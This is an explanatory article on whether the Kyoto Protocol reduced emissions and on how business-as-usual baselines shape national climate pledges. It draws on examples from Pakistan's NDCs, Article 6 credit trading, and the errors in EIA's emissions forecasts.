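Canada's twin was about 65% United States, 25% Malta and 5% Albania, and the rest was other countries. Malta can stand in for part of Canada because the method sets every place's emissions to 1 in the year of ratification and tracks only the changes. Almer and Winkler also built twins from American states, which never had Kyoto limits and are more like the countries with targets. Canada's twin made of states was 73% Nevada, 17% District of Columbia and 10% Delaware. From 2003 to 2010, Canada's emissions stayed within 3% of those of the twin made of countries, and ranged from 5% below to 13% above those of the twin made of states.

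To see whether such a gap could arise by chance, Almer and Winkler repeated the procedure for places that had no target, where the true effect is zero. They called a result significant only if the gap, relative to the twin's error before the treaty, was larger than in all 19 placebo cases.

They found no lasting cut in any of the 15 countries. The comparison with states gives 128 yearly estimates. Only one, for Belgium in 2005, shows significantly lower emissions, at 12% below its twin, while 26 show significantly higher emissions. Norway in 2010 was 77% above its twin, and it is hard to believe that a promise to limit emissions raised them by that much.

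The twins seem the more likely cause. Among countries with estimates for both 2005 and 2006, seven had twins that were more than 40% Nevada, and their estimated effects jumped by 9 to 32 percentage points between those years. A sudden change in Nevada would explain this better than simultaneous changes in Canada, Spain, Finland and four other countries. Almer and Winkler report that their conclusion holds when they leave out Nevada and Delaware.

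The method would also struggle to detect an effect of 7%. Before ratification, 12 of the 15 twins made of countries typically missed actual emissions by more than 7%, as did 8 of the 15 made of states. The results therefore rule out large cuts more firmly than small ones. The wording changed slightly between versions. Almer and Winkler's early paper on seven countries, *The Effect of Kyoto Emission Targets on Domestic CO2 Emissions*, left open the possibility of an effect in Great Britain, while their 2017 journal version reports "very little evidence" of a reduction.

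*The Kyoto protocol: Empirical evidence of a hidden success* (Maamoun, 2019) uses a generalised form of the method that estimates one average effect for all countries with targets. This form finds the shared influences on emissions in the comparison countries, measures how strongly each country with a target responded to them before the treaty, and uses this to project what that country would have emitted without Kyoto. Averaging over many countries makes a small effect easier to detect. The estimated reduction is again about 7% relative to emissions without the protocol. Maamoun argues that the protocol's effect should be judged collectively because it was a collective agreement.

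Bayer and Aklin (2020) studied the EU's emissions trading system rather than the Kyoto treaty itself. Using counterfactuals for separate sectors, they estimated that the scheme saved about 1.2 billion tonnes of CO2 between 2008 and 2016, or 3.8%, which is almost half the reduction EU governments had promised under Kyoto. A cut of that size would be too small to detect given the errors in most of Almer and Winkler's twins. The estimate is evidence that Kyoto reduced emissions only if the EU would not have set up the scheme without the treaty.

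### Why the answers differ

| Study | Countries and years | Comparison | Estimated effect on domestic CO2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aichele and Felbermayr | 40 countries, 1997–2007 | 12 countries without targets | About −7% |
| Grunewald and Martinez-Zarzoso | 170 countries, 1992–2009 | Matched countries without targets | About −7% |
| Almer and Winkler | 15 Western countries, 1980–2010 | Twins made of countries or US states | No lasting cut |
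| Maamoun | 153 countries, 1995–2012 | Projection from countries without targets | About −7% |

Much of the disagreement concerns the former Soviet bloc. About a third of the countries that Grunewald and Martinez-Zarzoso list as having targets had belonged to it or to Yugoslavia, and the study's data begin in 1992, while industry there was still collapsing. Average emissions in these countries were therefore lower after ratification than before it, regardless of the treaty's effect, and controlling for income may remove only part of the difference. Almer and Winkler left these countries out because their targets required no effort. To show the size of the shock, they combined Illinois and Rhode Island into a comparison for Poland. Poland's emissions were 12% below the comparison in 1990 and 42% below it by 2000. They conjecture that such countries account for at least part of the 7–10% reductions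 found in other studies.

Governments knew their targets from 1997, mostly ratified from 2002, and had to meet the limits only from 2008. A comparison that starts at ratification misses any cuts the targets prompted before then. If governments waited until the limits applied, data that end in 2009 or 2010 include only two or three years of the period that counted, all of them affected by the recession. Almer and Winkler tried 1997, the year of ratification and 2004 as starting dates and got similar results.

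The treaty may also have changed emissions in the comparison countries. Through the Clean Development Mechanism, industrialised countries paid for projects that cut emissions in developing ones, which hid part of any effect of the targets. Trade can make the effect look larger than it is. If a factory that emits a million tonnes moves from a country with a target to one without, the gap between them widens by two million tonnes while world emissions stay the same. Twins made of American states avoid the problem with the projects, but factories could move there too. Almer and Winkler add that no such comparison can detect an effect on every country at once, such as greater public awareness, because no unaffected country would be left to compare against.

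Self-selection also affects how studies group countries. Grunewald and Martinez-Zarzoso appear to put Canada with the countries that had no obligations, because it withdrew, whereas Almer and Winkler count it as having a target. Canada's emissions were far over its limit, so moving it into the comparison group makes the targets look more effective.

In the newest study, *International environment agreements and emissions reduction*, Nguyen, Ngo and Tiwari (2026) compare each country that ratified Kyoto only with countries that had not yet ratified, using data on 197 countries from 1990 to 2020. This avoids comparing late ratifiers, such as Australia in 2007, with countries that ratified in 2002 and had already been affected by the treaty. They conclude that ratifying Kyoto lowered carbon dioxide emissions, and find no clear effect of the Doha Amendment. But they count ratification by any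 country, and most of those countries had no target, so their result is weak evidence on whether the targets themselves worked. They also write that all countries ratified, though the United States never did.

The researchers still disagree. Winkler says in Climate Foresight's *No, it wasn't successful* that nobody will ever get a definitive answer, but that any reductions were minimal. Maamoun says in Climate Foresight's *Yes, it was a success* that the world would have been worse off without the protocol, even if its targets were not ambitious enough.

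### How deep were the targets?

These estimates can be used to check depth, which is counterfactual emissions minus the pledged level. Governments received 57.6 billion units for the five years, or about 11.5 billion a year, and emitted about 9.1 billion tonnes a year, 2.4 billion less. If the targets lowered emissions by 7%, counterfactual emissions were about 9.8 billion tonnes a year, and the combined limit had a depth of minus 1.7 billion. If the targets had no effect, the depth was minus 2.4 billion. This calculation is rough because the 7% refers to carbon dioxide and to an average country, but the depth was clearly negative, since the targets would have had to lower emissions by more than 20% to make it positive.

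The answer can differ for individual countries. The nine that exceeded their limits had targets below business as usual, unless the targets themselves raised emissions. Four of them, Austria, Japan, Norway and Spain, are in Almer and Winkler's sample, and none shows a lasting cut against its twin. The nine could comply by buying units and credits, so the effect of their targets depended on whether those represented real cuts or hot air.

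Events can also change a target's depth after governments have agreed it. Japan shut down its nuclear plants after the Fukushima accident of 2011 and still complied, as Climate Home News points out. Replacing nuclear power with fossil fuels raised the counterfactual, so the target became harder to meet than it had looked in 1997. Aichele and Felbermayr's results suggest that depth can also overstate a target's ambition. It counts only emissions inside a country's borders, so a government can meet a deep target partly by importing goods that its own industry used to make.

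## What happens when a country writes its own baseline?

Under the Kyoto Protocol, Poland and Hungary gained room to emit by choosing a favourable base year, but reviewers could at least check what the two countries had emitted in that year. A government that promises a cut below BAU relies on its own forecast, and nobody can check a forecast until the target year arrives. The pledge takes one line of arithmetic:

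**pledged emissions = BAU projection × (100% − promised cut)**

A pledge to cut emissions 30% below a projection of 200 million tonnes allows 140 million tonnes, the same as a pledge to make no cut from a projection of 140 million.

### How assumptions set the projection

Forecasters often begin with the Kaya identity, which splits a country's emissions into three factors:

**emissions = population × GDP per person × emissions per unit of GDP**

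The first two factors together give the size of the economy. Growth compounds, so a modest change in the yearly rate makes a large difference. An economy that grows by 5% a year is 1.8 times as large after twelve years, and one that grows by 9% is 2.8 times as large.

Assumptions about energy affect the third factor, emissions per unit of GDP. A forecaster who expects new power stations to burn coal will project that this figure stays high, while one who expects cheap solar panels will project that it falls. A solar subsidy already in force lowers the BAU only if the forecaster accounts for it.

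Land use fits the formula badly because emissions from cattle, rice fields and cleared forest do not rise in step with GDP. The forecaster needs separate assumptions about herds and the rate of clearing. Vashold and Crespo Cuaresma, in *A unified modelling framework for projecting sectoral greenhouse gas emissions*, leave land use out of their projections, partly because researchers do not agree on how to count it.

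### Pakistan's two projections

Pakistan's 2021 NDC projects BAU emissions of 1,603 million tonnes in 2030, 227% above the 490 million tonnes the government reports for 2018. The government promised to stay 15% below the projection unconditionally, and a further 35% below it with international support. This pledge was firmer than the one in the country's first NDC, of 2016, which the energy research firm Enerdata describes as an entirely conditional cut of 20%.

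Four years later, *Pakistan's Third Nationally Determined Contribution (NDC 3.0)* (2025) extended the target to 2035. Enerdata's *Pakistan's new NDC targets 50% cut in GHG emissions by 2035* gives the new BAU as 2,559 million tonnes. The conditional part now depends on $565.7 billion of international finance, access to technology and comparable effort by other countries.

| | 2021 NDC, for 2030 | 2025 NDC, for 2035 |
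|---|---|---|
| BAU projection (million tonnes) | 1,603 | 2,559 |
| Unconditional cut | 15% | 17% |
| Emissions allowed | 1,363 | 2,124 |
| Compared with 2018 | 2.8 times | 4.3 times |
| Cut including the conditional part | 50% | 50% |
| Emissions allowed | 802 | 1,280 |
| Compared with 2018 | 1.6 times | 2.6 times |

The unconditional percentage went up by two points, and the emissions it allows went up by more than half.

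The 2030 projection assumes that the economy grows by 9% a year, according to Climate Analytics' *What is Pakistan's pathway to limit global warming to 1.5°C?*, which notes that this is far above the historical trend and other forecasts. Even 9% is not enough to produce 1,603 million tonnes. The Kaya identity gives the following results for 2030, starting from 490 million in 2018:

| GDP growth per year | Emissions per unit of GDP | Emissions in 2030 (million tonnes) |
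|---|---|---|
| 9% | Rise by 16% over the twelve years | 1,603 |
| 9% | Stay the same | 1,378 |
| 5% | Stay the same | 880 |
| 5% | Fall by 1% a year | 780 |

If Pakistan's GDP grew by 5% a year and its emissions per unit of GDP did not fall, it would emit 880 million tonnes. Its unconditional target of 1,363 million is 55% higher, so meeting it would require no cuts. If emissions per unit of GDP fell by 1% a year instead, the country would meet its full target of 802 million, including the conditional part, without deliberate effort. These emissions estimates are rough and probably too high, because nearly half of Pakistan's emissions come from farming, forestry and other land use, and those emissions need not grow as fast as GDP.

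Actual emissions have grown slowly, by about 3% a year since 2018. They were 521 million tonnes in 2021 and 585 million in 2024, according to the national inventory. Emissions would have to more than double in six years to reach even the unconditional limit for 2030.

The University of Maryland Center for Global Sustainability's *2035 NDC Assessment* (2026) concludes that the new BAU also "appears to be overestimated". In a standard middle-of-the-road scenario, Pakistan's GDP grows by roughly 56% between 2025 and 2035. If emissions grew as fast, they would reach about 910 million tonnes, well under the 1,280 million tonnes that Pakistan has set as its target if others pay. The center also finds that Pakistan's emissions may already have peaked. One international dataset shows emissions outside land use falling by 2% a year since 2021, though another dataset and the national inventory show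 them still rising. Wind and solar power grew from 3% of Pakistan's electricity in 2020 to 13% in 2024, largely because people imported cheap Chinese solar panels. A projection that leaves out such a change will be too high, even if the forecaster did not mean to inflate it.

The two NDCs are also hard to reconcile. Climate Analytics reports that the 2021 NDC projected BAU emissions of 5.4 tonnes per person in 2050, with a population of 338 million. That comes to about 1,825 million tonnes. The 2025 NDC projects 2,559 million tonnes in 2035.

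ProPakistani's *Pakistan Demands $565.7 Billion in Climate Finance in New UN Submission* (2025), a news report, repeats the government's claim to have reduced emissions by 37% between 2021 and 2025 without international aid. Recorded emissions rose in those years, so the claim makes sense only against BAU. If BAU emissions grew at a constant rate from 490 million tonnes in 2018 to 1,603 million in 2030, they would be about 980 million in 2025, and 37% below that is about 620 million, which is close to the inventory's trend. If the government did calculate it this way, Pakistan was already 37% below BAU without aid when it promised to be 17% below BAU in 2035.

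### Checking other countries' projections

Climate College's *Facts4COP21* looked for inflated baselines before the 2015 Paris conference. The University of Melbourne researchers compared the baseline stated or implied in every government pledge made relative to BAU with their own projection, which they built from the latest recorded emissions and the growth rates in the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's fifth assessment report. By that comparison, Indonesia's baseline was too high by up to 889 million tonnes, Turkey's by up to 752 million tonnes and Paraguay's by up to 300%.

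These are upper estimates. Turkey emitted about 600 million tonnes in 2018, so an excess of 752 million would mean that either its forecast was extremely high or the comparison path was low. The Melbourne team meant its paths to show emissions with no climate policy, so existing policies do not explain the gaps.

Vashold and Crespo Cuaresma, economists in Vienna, later made a more thorough check. They projected emissions to 2050 for 173 countries, which produce 99% of the world's greenhouse gases outside land use. Their method has four steps:

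1. Divide each country's emissions among five sectors: energy, industry, transport, buildings and agriculture.
2. Apply the Kaya identity to each sector, with its own figure for emissions per unit of GDP.
3. Estimate how that figure changes over time, using a statistical model that predicts it from past values of emissions, income, population, age, education and urbanisation. The model pools the evidence from all countries, and lets a country differ from the others where its own history supports this.
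4. Project the figure forward, taking future population and GDP from the middle-of-the-road scenario.

On the resulting BAU path, technology and climate policy keep changing at about their past pace, so the path carries forward the effect of policies that a government had adopted by 2018, when the emissions data end. The same method applies to every country, so no government's hopes for its own economy affect the result.

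The BAU emissions that Indonesia, Iran and Turkey projected for 2030 are more than 50% above the middle estimate by Vashold and Crespo Cuaresma, who say all three countries might meet their unconditional targets without substantial changes in policy or technology. In Mexico, most of the gap between the government's projection and the researchers' projection comes from the energy sector.

A gap of 50% is large even compared with the model's own uncertainty. The model gives a range that has a 68% chance of containing the true value. For energy-sector emissions in 2050, two decades further ahead, the top of that range is 37% above the middle estimate for Indonesia and 22% above it for Iran. However, these ranges are too narrow, because the model takes future economic growth as given. If Turkey's economy grew much faster than in the middle-of-the-road scenario, its emissions could be above the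 range.

Different definitions of BAU may also explain part of the gap. A government that leaves existing policies out of its projection will get a higher figure than a model that extends past policy trends, and both can be right under their own definitions. The comparison is also weaker because the model doesn't cover land use, which accounts for about a quarter of all the cuts that countries promise in their NDCs. To check their method, Vashold and Crespo Cuaresma compared their world total with those of five widely used global models. Four of the five were close to it, but the agreement was worse for individual regions.

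These figures don't show why a government's forecast was high. Crespo Cuaresma told FinChannel, a business news site, that the three countries were "probably overstating" their forecasts to make their planned cuts look more effective, as an economist would expect. He suggested an independent scientific watchdog. FinChannel's summary makes the broader claim that many countries' pledges require essentially no departure from BAU. The study compared total emissions for only three countries, which the two economists selected, so it cannot show how common inflated forecasts are.

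### The case for measuring against BAU

A government with a fast-growing economy has good reasons to avoid a base-year target. If it promises to stay 20% above 2015 emissions and the economy then grows twice as fast as expected, it may have to break its pledge or restrict its power supply. Pakistanis emitted 2.4 tonnes each in 2023, against a world average of 6.6, and few people would argue that they should stay at that level. A BAU target lets a government promise to keep emissions below what they would otherwise have been, even if they still rise.

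If the Paris Agreement had allowed only base-year targets, some governments might not have joined. *The Illusion of Crediting Space* (Soezer, Rentería and colleagues, 2026) adds that the open format lets each government treat its pledge as its own.

Not every government inflates its baseline on purpose, and a self-written baseline can be too low. Malawi projected BAU emissions of 19.3 million tonnes in 2030 but had already emitted 25.3 million in 2022. To meet even its unconditional target, it would have to cut emissions by more than a quarter between 2022 and 2030. Soezer and colleagues conclude that Malawi's baseline may need revising upwards.

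Missing data is a weaker reason to use a BAU baseline. Many poor countries lack complete inventories (Sri Lanka's, for example, stops at 2021), which makes it hard to establish emissions in a past year. But a projection needs a starting point too, so an error in the inventory carries over into the BAU and grows with it. A country without good data would do better to promise particular measures. Ghana, for example, has pledged 64 million tonnes of cuts over 2021–2030 from 34 listed measures, "without reference to either a static or dynamic baseline" for the country as a whole. Someone still has to estimate what would have happened without each measure, but this is easier for a single wind farm than for a whole economy.

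### Static and dynamic baselines

A government can use a static baseline, which fixes the BAU projection when it makes the pledge, or a dynamic one, which it recalculates later with new data. Suppose the invented country from earlier promises to stay about 11% below its BAU projection of 140 million tonnes, which leaves out existing climate policies. By 2035, forecasters know how fast the economy has grown and work out what BAU emissions would have been.

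| Growth by 2035 | Recalculated BAU | Limit with a static baseline | Depth | Limit with a dynamic baseline | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As forecast | 140 | 125 | 15 | 125 | 15 |
| Slower | 120 | 125 | −5 | 107 | 13 |
| Faster | 160 | 125 | 35 | 143 | 17 |

The static baseline fixes the number of tonnes, but the effort needed to meet the target depends on how the economy performs. After a recession it produces hot air, meaning surplus allowances that required no effort, as the Kyoto targets did in Russia. After a boom the target may become so demanding that the government abandons it. The dynamic baseline keeps the effort steady by letting the number of tonnes change with the economy, so in the boom the country can emit 18 million tonnes more than it first appeared to promise.

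A dynamic baseline would make Pakistan's pledge much tighter. With 5% GDP growth and constant emissions per unit of GDP, a target of 15% below BAU in 2030 would be about 750 million tonnes instead of 1,363 million.

A government that recalculates its baseline still wants to meet its target, so it still has a reason to choose high figures. It must also remove the effect of its own policies from the new projection. If a carbon tax has cut emissions by 10 million tonnes and the new BAU starts from the lower level, the government loses credit for the tax and faces a tighter target. Recalculation also means that businesses that need to plan ahead cannot know the limit until the target year is close.

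The OECD's *Accounting for baseline targets in NDCs* examines what can go wrong when governments update their baselines. It separates updated assumptions about what drives emissions, such as growth, from improved methods of measurement, and considers when each kind of update should apply. It also looks at the effect of keeping methods the same throughout the period of an NDC. Suppose statisticians discover that cattle in the invented country produce 10 million tonnes more methane than they had thought. Recorded emissions rise by 10 million although nothing has changed on the farms. If the baseline stays at 140, the country has to make real cuts to offset a change in measurement. If the government raises the baseline but reports its emissions by the old method, the country can emit 9 million tonnes more and still meet its target. The baseline and the reported emissions have to change together,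 and outsiders can confirm that they have only if the government publishes how it calculated both. For this reason the OECD paper also considers what governments should report for review.

Independent projections also change. The 2050 transport figures of Vashold and Crespo Cuaresma imply global BAU emissions of about 72 billion tonnes that year. When Yankov, Almeida and Vashold (2025) updated the public data tool built on this work, the 2050 figure was 67.2 billion. Some of the difference may come from changes in what the tool counts, but a pledge measured against the older figure would allow more emissions than the same pledge measured against the newer one.

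### Revising the base year

Targets measured from a base year have the same problem, because governments revise their records of past emissions. Russia gained 535 million Kyoto units through such a revision. A new method loosens a percentage target if it raises the estimate for the base year by a larger proportion than the estimates for recent years. If it raises every year's estimate by the same proportion, the target is as strict as before.

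Brazil is the best-known case under the Paris Agreement. In its first NDC, it aimed to cut emissions to 43% below 2005 levels by 2030. Its inventory at the time put 2005 emissions at about 2.1 billion tonnes, so the target was about 1.2 billion. When Brazil updated the NDC in December 2020, it kept the 43%, but a newer inventory put 2005 emissions at about 2.8 billion tonnes, which raised the target to about 1.6 billion. The target had weakened by 400 million tonnes, although the headline percentage had not changed. Brazil went back to 1.2 billion in 2023, after a change of government. A pledge in tonnes would have avoided the problem if the government had also stated which inventory method it used.

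### When a country can sell the difference

As with Kyoto's surplus allowances, an inflated baseline does little direct harm until another country buys the unused room and emits more.

Article 6 of the Paris Agreement allows such sales in two forms. Governments can make deals directly with each other, or a project can earn credits through a central, UN-supervised mechanism that succeeds Kyoto's Clean Development Mechanism. In both cases the traded unit is one tonne of emissions that the seller has avoided, officially called an internationally transferred mitigation outcome. To avoid counting the same tonne twice, the two countries make a corresponding adjustment. The seller adds the tonnes it has sold to its reported emissions before comparing them with its NDC, and the buyer subtracts them.

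The invented country will emit 120 million tonnes under current policies and has pledged 125. A factory there replaces its boilers, earns credits for 5 million tonnes and sells them to a company abroad, which then emits 5 million tonnes more. If the factory would have replaced the boilers anyway, the country still emits 120 million tonnes, and the adjustment for the sold credits brings its official figure to 125, just within its pledge. Both governments comply, but the world emits 5 million tonnes more than it would have without the sale.

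If the pledge had been 120 million tonnes, the official figure of 125 would exceed it, and the government would have to cut 5 million tonnes elsewhere. A strict national target makes up for a bad credit, as it did for the few Joint Implementation hosts without a surplus. The corresponding adjustment cannot do this alone, because it records the sale correctly even when the credit doesn't represent a real cut in emissions.

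Trade in emissions credits also gives governments a new motive to inflate their baselines, because every extra tonne in the projection may be worth money. Without trade, a high baseline brings only good publicity.

Drawing on a 2017 study by the Stockholm Environment Institute, Carbon Market Watch estimated in 2019 that Paris-era hot air could total 18.7 to 28.3 billion tonnes over 2021–2030. It added up the difference between pledge and BAU in every country whose pledged emissions were above BAU. There were 50 to 73 such countries, and Russia accounted for about a fifth of the total. The lower figure pairs the strictest reading of each pledge with the highest BAU estimate, and the upper figure pairs the loosest reading with the lowest BAU estimate. Even the lower figure is well above the 12 to 13 billion tonnes left over from Kyoto's first period.

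The estimate covers the first round of pledges, and most countries have submitted new ones since. It is also the most that countries could sell, and nobody expected them to sell all of it. Using BAU projections that include existing policies would produce more hot air, because those projections are lower. To contain the problem, the group proposed barring countries with such pledges from selling their surplus or carrying it into the next NDC period.

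### Eight countries with something to sell

Soezer and colleagues examined whether eight countries that host or want to host Article 6 projects had any reductions to spare. They compared each country's latest reported emissions, rather than a forecast, with its 2030 target, once for the unconditional part alone and once for the full target. Ghana and Sri Lanka do not fit this comparison because their targets add up cuts over several years. Bhutan's forests absorb more than the country emits, so it already meets its goal of carbon neutrality. The table shows the other five.

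| Country | 2022 emissions against the unconditional target (million tonnes) | 2022 emissions against the full target (million tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| Cambodia | 48.8 below | 2.9 above |
| Kenya | 20.2 below | 15.9 above |
| Burundi | 4.4 below | 3.6 below |
| Rwanda | 2.3 below | 0.4 above |
| Malawi | 7.2 above | 12.5 above |

Four of the five countries seem to have emissions reductions to sell if only the unconditional target counts, but only one seems to if the full target counts. UN guidance does not specify which target to use. A government that sells reductions beyond its unconditional target may be selling the same ones it has asked donors to pay for.

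Soezer and colleagues attribute most of the apparent room to the way governments designed their targets and baselines. The evidence is stronger for some countries than for others. Burundi's BAU for 2030 is three times its 2022 emissions, which would take growth of 15% a year. The study's BAU figure for Cambodia is about twice the country's 2022 emissions, but it is the government's projection for 2035, so it implies growth of about 6% a year. That rate is high but possible for a country industrialising quickly. Using a 2035 figure for a 2030 target also makes Cambodia's room look larger than it is. A country can be below its target now and still have to work to meet it, because emissions in growing economies will rise between 2022 and 2030.

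Where the target does bind, corresponding adjustments make governments careful about exporting credits. Kenya recently refused to authorise credit exports from KOKO Networks, which supplies clean cooking fuel. Soezer and colleagues cite signs that the credits were of doubtful quality, but they also call the refusal a predictable response from a government that might miss its own target and have to explain why. Exporters in countries with inflated baselines are less likely to be refused, so the accounting rules may steer buyers towards countries whose credits are worth least.

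Poor inventories can distort the accounts in the other direction. Suppose a stove project saves a million tonnes of emissions from firewood, but the national inventory estimates firewood use from population, so the saving never appears in it. If the government authorises the sale of the project's credits, it adds a million tonnes to its reported emissions with no matching fall, and the country appears to emit more because it hosted a successful project.

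### Baselines below BAU

At the Glasgow climate conference in 2021, governments agreed that the baselines used to calculate Article 6 credits must be below BAU. Under the Clean Development Mechanism, a project had usually earned credits for everything it saved compared with BAU, measured per unit of output. For the new central mechanism, governments listed three ways to set the baseline:

- the emissions of the best technology available
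- a benchmark at least as strict as the average of the best-performing comparable activities
- existing or past emissions, adjusted downwards

A wind farm that generates 100 million kilowatt-hours a year, replacing electricity from a grid that emits 650 grams of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour, would earn credits for 65,000 tonnes a year under a BAU baseline. If the supervisors require a baseline 10% lower, it would earn 58,500. The other 6,500 tonnes can't be sold as credits, which leaves some margin in case the original estimate was too high. A wind farm that would have been built anyway would still earn 58,500 credits without cutting emissions any further, so the supervisors must also test whether the project depended on the money from credits.

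The rule requiring a baseline below BAU applies to projects, not to the BAU projections in NDCs. A wind farm in Pakistan that sells credits through the central mechanism has to follow this rule, but the government will count the sale against a 2035 national target that, without foreign support, allows 3.6 times the country's 2024 emissions.

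## Which counterfactual should analysts use?

An independent forecaster has no reason to inflate a country's baseline, but still has to decide what the baseline should represent. Analysts mostly choose among five options.

| Baseline | What the analyst assumes | What a comparison with the pledge shows |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen status quo | Emissions stay at their level when the government signed | Whether the country has to emit less than it does now |
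| Extrapolated trend | Emissions keep changing at their recent yearly rate | Whether the country has to leave its recent path |
| No-climate-policy model run | Governments have no climate policies at all | How much old and new climate policies achieve together |
| Current-policies projection | Adopted policies continue and no others follow | How much more the government has to do |
| Forecast held at signing | Whatever forecasters expected on the day of the pledge | How much the government took on, as far as anyone could tell |

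A frozen status quo leaves the least to argue about because it uses emissions that statisticians have already recorded, though they sometimes revise the figures. An extrapolated trend also needs only past emissions, but it allows for growth, gradual efficiency gains and the effect of older policies without modelling any of them. Its weakness is that the analyst has to choose how many past years to include.

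The no-policy run is the fairest to governments that acted early. Suppose two countries would each emit 140 million tonnes without climate policy. One has policies that cut its emissions to 120 million, the other has none, and both pledge to emit 120 million. Measured against current policies, the first pledge has no depth and the second has a depth of 20 million tonnes, but measured against the no-policy run, both have a depth of 20 million.

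The case for the current-policies projection is that a pledge can change only future emissions. In the same example, the first government can keep its promise without adopting any new policies, and anyone deciding whether to press it for a stronger pledge needs to know that.

Analysts can judge a pledge against a forecast fixed on the day the government made it, which reflects what people knew at the time. This is a static baseline, and an analyst can make one by saving any of the other four candidates on that day. A later recession or boom then doesn't change the assessment, but the assessment also isn't corrected if the forecast turns out to be poor.

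### How wrong forecasts can be

The US Energy Information Administration (EIA) projects the country's energy-related carbon dioxide emissions in every edition of its *Annual Energy Outlook*. The main projection, the Reference case, is a current-policies projection because it assumes that current laws stay as they are and that policies with an end date expire on time. EIA's *Annual Energy Outlook 2022 Retrospective* (2022) compares past projections with actual emissions.

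The table uses 2019, the last year before the pandemic, when emissions were 5,142 million tonnes. The last two columns show how two simpler baselines would have done with EIA's historical figures. One holds emissions at the level of the last year on record when the edition came out, and the other extends the trend of the ten years up to then. The historical figures start in 1993, too late to calculate a ten-year trend for the first two rows.

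| Edition | EIA's projection for 2019 (million tonnes) | Error | Error of frozen status quo | Error of ten-year trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 | 7,141 | +39% | +7% | – |
| 2002 | 7,569 | +47% | +14% | – |
| 2005 | 7,427 | +44% | +14% | +35% |
| 2008 | 6,368 | +24% | +15% | +25% |
| 2010 | 5,826 | +13% | +13% | +17% |
| 2012 | 5,421 | +5% | +8% | +3% |

All the projections were too high, and up to 2008 the crudest baseline was much more accurate than the detailed energy model. Suppose the United States had promised in 2005 to keep its 2019 emissions at or below the 2005 level of 5,993 million tonnes. That pledge would have been 1,434 million tonnes, or 19%, below EIA's latest BAU projection at the time, which included existing policies. Actual emissions in 2019 were 851 million tonnes below the promised level.

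An early check would not have exposed the problem, because the 1998 edition's projections were within 4% of recorded emissions every year until 2005. By 2009, after the financial crisis, they were 21% too high. Even the 2008 edition's projection for 2009 was 11% too high.

The twelve editions from 1998 to 2009 all overestimated emissions ten years ahead, by 11% to 34% and by about a quarter on average. Many governments pledge cuts from their own projections that are smaller than this average error. Pakistan's unconditional target for 2035, for example, is 17% below BAU. The United States also has better statistics than most countries that use BAU targets, so forecasts for those countries are unlikely to be more accurate. Analysts can't take a quarter off every projection, though, because the errors have not all been in the same direction. The 1994 edition underestimated emissions in 2000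 by about 7%.

EIA names oil prices and economic growth, both inputs from outside the model, as the two main sources of error in its projections. It overestimated the energy used per dollar of GDP in 96% of its comparisons. Since 2006, its projections have been about 49% too high for coal power and 46% too low for solar power, on average.

Some of this follows from the rules of the Reference case. It assumed that tax credits for wind and solar power would expire on schedule, but Congress extended them several times. It also deliberately excludes new laws, which tend to reduce energy use per dollar of GDP. The gap between projection and outcome therefore combines bad luck and bad modelling with the effect of later policies, and EIA doesn't separate them. EIA credited both market and policy developments for the fall in its projections between the 2009 and 2013 editions.

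The frozen status quo performs well mostly because of the path US emissions happened to take. They rose from 5,185 million tonnes in 1993 to 6,001 million in 2007, then fell to slightly below their 1993 level. In a country with steady growth, the same method produces a baseline that is too low. A baseline for Pakistan frozen at 2018 emissions was already 16% too low by 2024.

### Baselines that absorb success

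An analyst worried about forecast error will want the newest projection, but that projection includes everything the government has done since it made the pledge.

Suppose two countries each promise in 2025 to emit no more than 100 million tonnes in 2035, and that each would emit 120 million under current policies. The first government passes a carbon tax and a law to close coal plants to keep its promise. The second does nothing. In 2028 forecasters update their projections.

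| | First country | Second country |
|---|---|---|
| Pledge for 2035 | 100 | 100 |
| Current-policies projection, 2025 | 120 | 120 |
| Current-policies projection, 2028 | 98 | 120 |
| Depth against the 2025 projection | 20 | 20 |
| Depth against the 2028 projection | −2 | 20 |

Measured against the newer projection, the first government's pledge is empty and contains hot air, while the second's is ambitious. Ranking pledges this way rewards governments for delay. The older projection correctly treats the two pledges alike, but it doesn't show that only the first country is on course to meet its pledge.

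The two comparisons fit together in one line:

**projection at signing − pledge = (projection at signing − latest projection) + (latest projection − pledge)**

For the first country, this is 20 = 22 + (−2), where 22 is the progress since the pledge and −2 is the effort still to come. An analyst who publishes both numbers doesn't have to choose between them. This only works if somebody saved an independent projection when the government made the pledge and both projections use the same methods and historical data. Otherwise a revision of the inventory will look like progress.

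A country's projected emissions can also fall without government action. Suppose the first country had passed no laws, and its projection had fallen from 120 to 98 because solar panels and batteries became cheaper. The arithmetic would be the same. Its pledge was demanding by the forecasts of 2025, but by 2028 it requires nothing. The government made the pledge in good faith, but the pledge did not cause the fall of 22 million tonnes. The second bracket, −2, is the useful number in this case because it shows that the government now has room to promise more.

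Even the new laws in the original example might have passed without the pledge, for instance to reduce air pollution. Researchers can test this only afterwards, and the studies of Kyoto show that doing so is hard.

Policy helped make clean technology cheap, which also complicates the choice of baseline. Hausfather, Peters and Forster's *On the death of RCP8.5* traces solar power from research at Bell Labs in the 1950s and the US Department of Energy in the 1970s to German and Japanese subsidies in the 1990s and 2000s, and then to huge Chinese investment. Pakistan had almost no influence on the price of the solar panels its people import, so a baseline for Pakistan can take that price as given. But a baseline for the whole world should use a higher price, because panels would have cost more if no country had adopted climate policies. Every country's pledge could therefore look empty when analysts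 test it alone, even if governments' policies together have greatly changed the path of emissions.

Expiring subsidies raise a smaller version of the same question. Under EIA's rule, renewing a tax credit counts as new effort by Congress. An analyst who expects renewal, because Congress has renewed the credit so often, would include it in the baseline and not count keeping it as new effort. Both approaches are defensible, but the choice can make a pledge look deep or shallow, so the forecaster has to state which one they used.

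### Was RCP8.5 business as usual?

The fiercest argument about a no-policy baseline has been over global emissions. In 2011 researchers published four standard scenarios for climate modellers, the representative concentration pathways (RCPs). The number in each name is the extra energy, in watts per square metre, that human emissions would be trapping by 2100. In RCP8.5, the highest, there is no climate policy, global carbon dioxide emissions triple by 2100 and coal use rises fivefold.

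McSweeney, Keating and Hausfather (2026) report in *Factcheck*, an article for the climate news site Carbon Brief, that RCP8.5 was at roughly the 90th percentile for emissions among the no-policy scenarios available at the time. Other no-policy scenarios had much lower emissions, some as low as RCP4.5. Yet many research papers called RCP8.5 "business as usual", as if it were the likely result of having no climate policy. Hausfather and colleagues blame this partly on poor communication between the energy modellers who write scenarios and the climate scientists who use them.

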